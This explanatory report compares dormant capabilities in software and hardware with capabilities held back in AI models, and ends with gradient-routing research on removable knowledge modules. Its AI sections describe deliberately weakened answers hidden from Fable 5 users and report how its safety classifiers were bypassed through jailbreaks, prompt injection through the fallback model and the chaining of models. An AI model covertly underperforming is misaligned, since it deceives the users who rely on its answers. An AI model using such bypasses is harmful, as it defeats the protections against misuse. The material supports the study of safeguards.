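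The flag worked as its programmers had set it up, and no outsider attacked Knight. The flag had kept Power Peg off for nine years only because nobody had set it to "yes". Power Peg had also become more dangerous during that time, because Knight kept changing the software around it.

### Deactivated code in aircraft software

Aircraft makers often have good reasons to install code that some aircraft will not use. For example, the same program may serve several configurations, with a hardware pin or a software option selecting which parts run. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that aviation regulators use, allows this if the developer can show that the unused code is intentional and under control. The European regulator EASA covers DO-178C and its European equivalent, ED-12C, in its current guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

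The standard distinguishes this deactivated code from dead code. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of "6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code [XYQ]*, quotes the definitions from the previous version, DO-178B. Dead code, which may be left over from a programming error, cannot run in any operational configuration and does not correspond to any requirement. Deactivated code is there by design, and either the developer never intends it to run, as with an unused part of an older component, or it runs only in certain configurations. Power Peg would fit the definition of deactivated code better than that of dead code, since Knight had chosen to leave it on the servers and the router could still call it.

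The 2012 revision tightened the rules for deactivated code. DO-178B had required a description of how the developer would keep such code from running, but gave no guidance on designing the protection. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a developer must now:

- trace the deactivated code to requirements, which shows that it is intentional
- identify it in the plan submitted for certification
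- explain in the plans how it will prevent accidental activation
- design and build a protection mechanism, and develop the deactivated code with the same care as the rest

Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces the older requirement for "a description of the means to ensure that the code cannot be enabled in ...", meaning the computer on the aircraft. Neither a promise not to use the code nor a test on another machine would be enough.

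Developers also have to account for code that their tests never reach. In structural coverage analysis, they run tests based on the software's requirements and record which code runs. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, this exposes dead code as well as gaps in the tests. If the untested part is deactivated code, the developer has to show why it did not run. DO-178C permits lighter checking, or development to a less demanding safety level, for code that the developer does not intend to run in any configuration.

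A long record of safe flights is weak evidence about code that never ran during those flights. DO-178C lets developers use a product's service history to support certification, but they have to consider whether any of its code was deactivated during that period. By the same reasoning, Knight's nine years without an incident showed only that the flag had stayed off, not what Power Peg would do if the flag were turned on.

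NASA is less willing to keep unused code. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as essentially the same problem and advises developers to remove both if possible, after checking that no other process uses them. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* warns that code believed to be unreachable still poses a risk if it runs by accident. But the agency lets engineers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of leaving it in, since removing code can introduce new errors.

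Among these cases, DO-178C comes closest to a working rule for shipping dormant features safely. However, it is meant to prevent accidental activation, and a mechanism that prevents a wiring mistake may not stop someone who is trying to get past it. It also depends on knowing which lines of code perform which function, and developers usually don't know this about an AI model's weights.

### The locked scenes in San Andreas

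Rockstar Games left a sexually explicit mini-game in the code of the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* but made it inaccessible in normal play. Players deliberately unlocked it. The discs also held unused images that could make female characters appear nude.

According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two, submitted the PlayStation 2 version for an age rating in September 2004 without mentioning the hidden material. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the US industry's ratings body, rated it M, for players aged 17 and over. At the time, the ESRB had no published rule requiring companies to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code.

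The PlayStation 2 version went on sale in October 2004, and versions for PCs and the Xbox followed on June 7, 2005. Two days later, enthusiasts posted a small program called Hot Coffee that unlocked the mini-game on a PC. Console players eventually reached it too, but they had to modify or add hardware, install special software and enter cheat codes.

The PlayStation 2 discs had contained the same mini-game for about eight months when Hot Coffee appeared, two days after the PC release. PC owners could alter the game's files much more easily, which probably explains much of the difference, though some enthusiasts may have been studying the PlayStation 2 version for months. Once somebody had written the program, other players needed no skill to use it.

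ESRB (2005) revoked the rating on July 20, after confirming that the material was on the final discs of all three versions. It re-rated the game AO, for adults only, and most retailers decided not to sell it under that label. Take-Two put the cost of returned games at $24.5 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The companies also released a patch to disable Hot Coffee, but it worked only on copies whose owners installed it. In September 2005 they released a new M-rated version without the hidden material.

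The ESRB then told publishers to disclose any locked material that could affect a rating, or remove it from the disc. In an e-mail quoted in Game Developer's *ESRB demands publisher audit for hidden game content*, it explained that a scene still mattered even if the game's code bypassed it. It also asked publishers to review every game released since September 1, 2004, and to report undisclosed material by January 9, 2006. They could face penalties if a player later unlocked something they had failed to report.

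The Federal Trade Commission imposed similar duties on Take-Two and Rockstar. Its *Decision and Order* (2006) defined a game's content to include software that could display scenes or play sounds "regardless of whether respondents have disabled it for game play". The companies had to set up a system to review all such content before applying for a rating. They also had to disclose anything relevant on the packaging and in advertising, unless they had already told the ratings board about it. Each violation could cost up to $11,000. The order was due to expire on July 17, 2026, unless the government went to court over a violation before then.

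ESRB still requires publishers of boxed games to disclose locked content relevant to the rating. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, its testers may play a game after release to check that the disclosure was complete, and ESRB can fine publishers up to $1 million. But testers would not have found the San Andreas mini-game through ordinary play, so the rule depends heavily on publishers knowing what is on their discs and reporting it.

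The rule also covers only finished material that a publisher has locked away. ESRB did not apply it to *Manhunt 2*, in which players removed a blur from violent scenes. According to GamesRadar's *Manhunt 2 UNCENSORED video and ESRB's response*, ESRB explained that the publisher had already disclosed the scenes and that players could reach them in the normal game. The blur was more like an output filter than a locked feature, but a parent might not see much difference between unlocking a scene and unblurring one.

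### Satellites built without the switch

The US government took a different approach with the Global Positioning System (GPS). It had used a feature called Selective Availability to make the civilian signal less accurate for national security reasons. Ordinary receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres, according to The Register's *New GPS sats to lack Selective Availability* (2007), while American and allied forces could use a separate encrypted signal.

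President Bill Clinton ordered an end to the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals in May 2000. The government set the error to zero across all the satellites at once, and existing receivers became accurate to between 10 and 20 metres, or better, without modification. But the satellites could still degrade the signal. The government states on its web page *Selective Availability* that it has no intention of ever using the feature again. It gave the same assurance six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when users might have expected it to change its mind.

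In September 2007 the U.S. government announced that the next generation of GPS satellites, GPS III, would not have Selective Availability. The Department of Defense acknowledged in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) that this would "not materially improve the performance of the system". The decision was meant to remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007), the White House also presented it as a commitment to people who relied on GPS for peaceful purposes.

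This decision meant that the new satellites would lack the capability rather than carry it in dormant form. Seven years without its use had not fully reassured users, because measuring a signal's current accuracy does not show whether a satellite could degrade it later. Removing the feature gives a stronger guarantee, since a future president could not restore it by sending a command. Users still have to trust the government that the new satellites lack it, because they cannot inspect a satellite in orbit.

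The government could make this commitment because the military was developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy by blocking the signal in a particular region. Selective Availability worked only worldwide, so using it against one country would have affected everyone else. Without a substitute, the government might have been much less willing to give up the feature.

The commitment has also taken a long time to put into effect. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026) lists 32 satellites as of April 13, 2026, only nine of them GPS III. The other 23, or 72%, belonged to earlier generations that the 2007 decision did not cover. The Space Force launched the tenth and last GPS III satellite on April 21, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System*. More than 18 years after the announcement, users were still relying on the promise made in 2000 for most of the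 satellites.

### Cases that came to notice

All of these cases became public because something happened. The table gives the event that brought each one to notice.

| Case | Kind | Time before the change | Why it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 45 missile space | Provision | At least 13 years, as planned | The navy announced an upgrade |
| Power Peg | Dormant capability | 9 years | Knight lost more than $460 million |
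| San Andreas on PC | Dormant capability | 2 days | Players posted a program to unlock it |
| GPS Selective Availability | Dormant capability, then removed from new satellites | 7 years from switch-off to the decision to remove it | The government announced the decision |

The cases therefore cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. To work out how often retired trading code runs by accident, a researcher would need to know how many brokers have such code on their servers, how long it has been there and how many accidents it has caused. Knight's loss is one accident, but it does not show how much retired code exists. It is consistent with one retired function in a hundred eventually causing trouble, or one in a million. Small accidents are probably missing too, because a firm that loses a few thousand dollars and deletes the code has little reason to tell anyone.

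The same problem can make the record of provisions look too favourable. A navy announces a £500 million contract to fill an empty space, but when it scraps a ship whose space was never filled, nobody is likely to report that. The Apache figures are more useful here because they cover all the helicopters the Army planned to leave without a radar, including those that never received one.

The ESRB's review of older games was closer to the evidence needed to calculate a failure rate, because it covered every game released after a fixed date, whether or not anyone had found hidden material in it. Dividing the number of games whose locked scenes were later unlocked by players by the total number with locked scenes would give a rate for that period. That rate would still apply only to games that people wanted to break into, on machines they could modify at home.

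## How AI developers hold back capabilities in released models

The public learned about Power Peg and the locked scenes in San Andreas only after something had gone wrong. By contrast, AI developers usually announce the capabilities they hold back, and some publish figures on how often their safeguards block a request. These figures cover ordinary use as well as accidents, but most come from the companies that sell the models.

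### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. About 150 organisations had received an earlier preview in April, according to TechSpot, and users reported finding more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. The ability to find such flaws would also help attackers, so Anthropic did not offer it to everyone.

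Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, including offensive tasks such as exploiting software flaws; biology and chemistry, where they flagged most requests; and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user.

Anthropic can lift these restrictions separately. Network defenders received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. All customers, approved or not, had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

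Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The Army saved the price of a radar on each Apache without one, but Anthropic had already trained the whole model and also had to pay for the safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

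### Harmless requests that the classifiers block

A classifier has access to a request but not to the intention behind it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison people.

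Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. This makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who tricks a classifier slightly may get only a harmless answer.

The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure combines attackers with everyone else, and most of the people affected were probably harmless. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one. Out of 1,000 sessions they would flag 50, of which 49 would be harmless.

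Rates for individual users can also differ widely from the average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the test.

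Anthropic narrowed the restrictions over the following months. On August 7 it announced that it had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the improvement was largest for everyday medical questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic had known the original classifier was too broad, but building a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

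Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on September 1. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the public use Fable to find flaws in source code. Anthropic still did not let them use it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws.

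Anthropic also published scores for both products on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long technical tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs and include no cybersecurity. He treats the 5.1-point gap as performance lost to the safeguards. This is plausible, since Anthropic also attributes the gap to them, but its exact size is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points. Anthropic also says the gap reflects earlier, less precise safeguards.

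The arrangement was the same for the 5.2 models, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9. Fable is open to everyone, and organisations can apply for Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The two models scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench-Science, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For cybersecurity and protein design, the Fable 5.2 column on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives only Mythos 5.2's scores. They are labelled as Mythos 5.2's, but buyers should not expect Fable to match them.

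False positives remain common in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers also check web pages, files and stored memories that the model reads, so they can block a request because of something the user did not write. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer. It charges only for requests about biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where it reports the fewest false positives, and not for those about cybersecurity.

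### How the safeguards have failed

Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that it could probably not prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It hoped to make the worst kind, universal jailbreaks that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, slow and expensive to find. In a bug bounty, which pays people to report faults, outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

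Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass within days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. If Anthropic's account is right, the safeguard failed, but the bypass did not expose the capability Anthropic most wanted to hold back. A new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

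The fallback model, Opus 4.8, created a different weakness because it is more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Citing Anthropic's safety document for the 5.1 models, paddo reports that every successful attack in one set of tests came through a response from the fallback model. Fable 5.1 might also have failed against those attacks, since the classifiers had sent the most suspicious requests elsewhere. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

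Trajectory Labs, an outside testing group, failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours and 6,500 requests. It got four working exploits when it also used a second, weaker model. Testing a restricted model by itself can therefore underestimate what a user could do with it. Similarly, an Apache without a radar could do more when another helicopter found the targets.

### The export-control order of June 12

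On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government acted on the Amazon report by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

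Anthropic could control access by subject and by approved customer, but it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality during a conversation, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had faced a similar problem with Selective Availability, which it could not limit to one country.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. But it argued that one narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

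On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 19 days. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations were using it.

The order showed that a government can have a hosted model switched off within an evening. Anthropic later promised to let government officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

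Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, but governments and developers had no agreed scale in June.

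### OpenAI's programmes for approved users

OpenAI also gives approved users more freedom, sometimes through a separate model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. The general public used GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders used GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals triggered by classifiers. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

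OpenAI illustrates the levels with a known software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration of how to exploit it. With trusted access, the model wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it. GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mostly in which requests it would carry out. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more skilled, and wrote that it might not score higher on every cybersecurity test.

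In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Many defenders had complained of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had just delayed its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public could use the model for defensive work such as code review but not for creating exploits, and OpenAI planned to give Daybreak users more access later.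 Like Anthropic, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI offers organisations two routes to its models for biological work. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a separate model built for work on molecules, proteins and genes. OpenAI released the model to qualified US organisations in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the other route, which gives approved organisations access to OpenAI's main models for biological work. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their research. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion without a refund.

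| Arrangement | What approved users receive | Same weights as the public model? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model behind Fable 5.2, with some safeguards relaxed | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier refusals | Probably |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A version trained to refuse less | No |
| GPT-Rosalind | A model built for the life sciences | No |

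GPT-Rosalind is the closest of these to equipment sold separately. OpenAI's public models probably have biological skill too, since there would otherwise be little reason to vet organisations that want to use them for biology.

### Outputs and tools that stay off

Developers also hold back whole types of output. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o as a single model that could take in and produce text, sound and images. OpenAI showed examples of the images then, but did not release this image output until March 2025. Until then, a separate model, DALL·E 3, made the pictures that ChatGPT users asked for.

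GPT-4o's image generation may have been finished but inaccessible to users during those ten months, like a radar that is installed but locked. OpenAI may also have needed the time to train the ability further. Outsiders could not tell which was true because the weights never left OpenAI's servers. The early examples prove only that some version of GPT-4o could make images in May 2024.

Programmers using a model through an API generally have to request tools such as web search and code execution, because these cost money and add risk. The fallback from Fable to Opus is also off by default in Anthropic's API. Unless the programmer sets it up, a blocked request returns a notice that the model has stopped. Because customers control these settings, the defaults protect them from surprises but do not stop a customer who intends harm.

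Agent software that runs on a customer's computer is easier to inspect than a hosted model. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and readers found feature flags for unannounced features, including an assistant that would keep working in the background. Programmers commonly ship unfinished features behind flags to test them before release. A flag shows that somebody wrote code for a feature, but not that the feature works or that Anthropic's servers would support it if a user turned it on.

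### Chameleon and Anole

Meta trained Chameleon to read and produce both text and images. In June 2024 it released the weights for versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters to researchers, but limited the models' output to text.

About three weeks later, Chern, Su, Ma and colleagues (2024) released *Anole*, a modified version of the smaller model that could produce images again, alone or mixed with text. They retrained fewer than 40 million parameters, less than 0.6% of the total, on about 6,000 images, which took around half an hour on eight high-end processors. A university laboratory could easily do this, whereas training Chameleon from scratch had required a large company's computing resources.

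Training on 6,000 images is far too little to teach a model to draw from scratch, so most of the ability must have survived in the weights Meta released, as if an Apache had shipped with its radar installed but the display disconnected. *Anole* presents mainly sample pictures, which makes it hard to judge how close the restored model came to the one Meta kept. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, the small amount of training needed matters more than the quality of the pictures.

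### Duties under the European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with held-back capabilities more directly than the American order did. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm.

The code accepts gating as a safety measure and lists vetted access as an example. But signatories must assess more than the public version of a model. They must try to bring out the model's capabilities with methods at least as strong as those of the people likely to misuse it, including fine-tuning where appropriate. They must also check that safeguards hold up against deliberate attack and, with some exceptions, give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic could not meet these requirements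 by testing Fable alone.

This resembles the ESRB's rule that publishers must disclose locked scenes, but it is wider in one respect, because developers must also look for dangerous capabilities they did not deliberately build. However, developers report their results to the EU's AI Office, and customers may see much less than the office does. The code also focuses on serious risks, so it gives developers no particular reason to report a dormant image generator that poses none.

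### What outsiders cannot see

Fable 5 originally had one restriction that users could not see. When it detected certain requests about developing advanced AI models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

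Anthropic's developer account gave a practical reason for initially making Fable 5's safeguards invisible, in a post that frb copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. But hiding a safeguard from attackers also keeps honest customers from knowing that an answer is worse than it could be.

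Without the disclosure, outsiders would have had trouble finding the restriction. If it affected 0.03% of requests, a random sample of *n* requests would include at least one affected request with probability 1 − 0.9997ⁿ. A tester would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one, and would then have to notice that one of the answers was weaker than it should have been. A tester who already suspected which subject was restricted could search much faster.

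Even a visible switch between models can be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had been used. This may explain why TechSpot described the switch as silent although Anthropic had promised to inform users.

When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. paddo credits an outside test by BridgeBench with showing that the weights had not changed and that the classifiers were sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Such a test can show that Fable's own answers are as good as before, which is consistent with unchanged weights, but only someone with access to the files could confirm that the weights are the same. For the same reason, the public depends on Anthropic's word that Fable and Mythos share the same weights.

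Independent testers could not measure the capabilities Anthropic held back in Fable 5, because they had no access to Mythos 5. Their results for Fable 5 could also become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusted a classifier. The data-retention rule kept some from testing at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions for 30 days.

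## Experiments with removable capability modules

Unlike the classifiers around Fable 5, the capability modules of Roland and colleagues are meant to keep a restricted subject out of the rest of the model. The researchers, most of them at the firm AE Studio, worked with Anthropic and published the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in July 2026. It resembles the Apache programme more closely than anything on sale, because the developer sets aside room for the module before building the rest of the model. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

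### Steering what each part of a network learns

For each batch of text, the training algorithm measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It uses this error, called the loss, to calculate a gradient, which shows how far and in which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Normally every batch changes every weight, so knowledge of different subjects ends up mixed together.

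*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from a given text. The developer labels some of the training data and blocks part of the gradient for it, so that it changes only the chosen part. The whole network is still used to make predictions.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined what it learned from the token "California" to one of the many numbers that pass between its layers. The model also tied that number to words including Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, though the researchers had not done the same for those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, it also tends to pick up related material that has no label. In another test, they added spare neurons to a small model, confined what it learned from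 stories about trees and forests to those neurons, and deleted them after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of each layer for biology articles and set those weights to zero after training. They then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to fine-tune the model until it predicted such text as well as an unrestricted model did. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount, while a model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

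Shilov and colleagues pointed out that one training run could produce both the full model and the restricted one. GRAM extends this idea to several subjects that the developer can turn on or off separately.

### A core network and four modules

Most language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main components. Attention relates the tokens in a text to each other, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLPs appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps a large MLP in every layer as the core and adds a much smaller one beside it for each restricted subject. The virology module consists of the small virology MLPs from all the layers.

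Each layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module and the only module turned on, the sum is E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in).

During training, the label on each batch determines which parts make the prediction and which parts learn from the error. The settings for the 800-million-parameter models were:

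| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, four batches in five | Core | Core |
| General text, one batch in five | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology, half of batches | Core and virology module | Virology module |
| Virology, other half | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |

The random modules in the second row train the core to work with or without modules. In the last row, the core learns from some of the restricted text, which improves the whole model but leaves some of the restricted subject in the core. Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in these experiments they were frozen only about half the time.

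Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on small models. When the core never learned from restricted text, removing the modules worked best, but general performance suffered. When the core always learned from restricted text, performance was close to that of an ordinary model, both in general and on the subjects that removing the modules was meant to eliminate.

After training, an operator chooses the indicators. Four modules, each on or off, give 16 combinations, which Roland and colleagues call capability profiles. They named an earlier version of the method after the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network learns which of its parts to use for each token. In GRAM the operator, not the network, chooses which modules are on, so the modules can be used for access control.

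### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score a model by how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Their baseline is a standard Transformer of the same size trained on all the data, including the restricted subjects. They record its loss on each subject throughout training and fit a curve:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

In this formula, s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Another model's score, called the compute ratio, is the step at which the baseline had the same loss as that model, divided by the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss. A model that scores 1 matches the finished baseline, and a model that scores 0.5 matches the baseline halfway through its training.

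Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.00 on virology papers, while a model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.15. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, the baseline reached a loss of 3.15 at step 20,000 × (3.00 ÷ 3.15)¹⁰, or about step 12,300. The compute ratio is 12,300 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.61.

The loss in this example is only 5% higher, but the score drops by 39% because the last small improvements in a training run take a lot of computing. A ratio of 0.61 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 61% of its virology knowledge. Even a model trained without any virology papers would score above zero, because those papers consist largely of ordinary English, which it can predict from its general training. The score should therefore be compared with that of a model trained on filtered data, which provides a baseline for having no knowledge of the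 subject.

### Children's stories without aliens

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters and assigned modules to four topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They assigned the other 44 topics to the core. For comparison, they trained five models from scratch on filtered data, one on the 44 general topics and four on those topics plus one of the remaining four.

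They also tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning each model on 128 stories from each topic it was meant to lack. The table gives average compute ratios for topics whose module was on ("kept") or off ("removed"). LoRA is a fine-tuning method that stores its changes in small add-ons, and MaxEnt is an unlearning method.

| Method | General topics | Kept | Removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
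|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored within 0.02 of data filtering in every column. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had not been trained on, because a story about aliens has much in common with other children's stories. MaxEnt looked moderately successful until fine-tuning restored almost all of the capability it had suppressed.

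DEMix, an earlier modular design without a large shared core, scored only 0.25 on the general topics because each module had to learn basic English from its own small set of stories. The shared core is therefore essential.

The difference is visible in sample stories that open with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. In the model's continuation, he found a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The restricted model wrote a different story without refusing or reporting that anything was missing. A customer of a commercial model built this way might get a poorly informed answer about viruses without knowing why, unless the developer added a notice.

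The method also worked with more modules. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted topics from four to 20, the score on general topics stayed at about 0.88. Scores on removed topics rose somewhat, to between 0.65 and 0.74, but remained well below the roughly 0.90 for kept topics. In principle, 20 modules allow more than a million profiles, though the team tested only a few.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

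For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects. Three (virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics) have both harmful and beneficial uses. The fourth, code in the programming language Lisp, stood in for a specialised or private collection of software. Each module had 49.2 million parameters.

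The general training text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones. Otherwise, a model might have scored badly on virology only because it had never seen a reference list or an equation.

Switching off GRAM's modules reduced performance on the restricted subjects about as much as leaving the material out of training, while performance on general text stayed close to the baseline. In a sentence about nuclear fission, the restricted model became much worse at predicting words such as "fission" and "scission" but not the ordinary words around them. This sentence was one of a few chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't prove that the losses are usually this selective.

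Roland and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens per subject. They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the result most favorable to the attacker. GRAM resisted the fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, but the effect of MaxEnt was mostly reversed.

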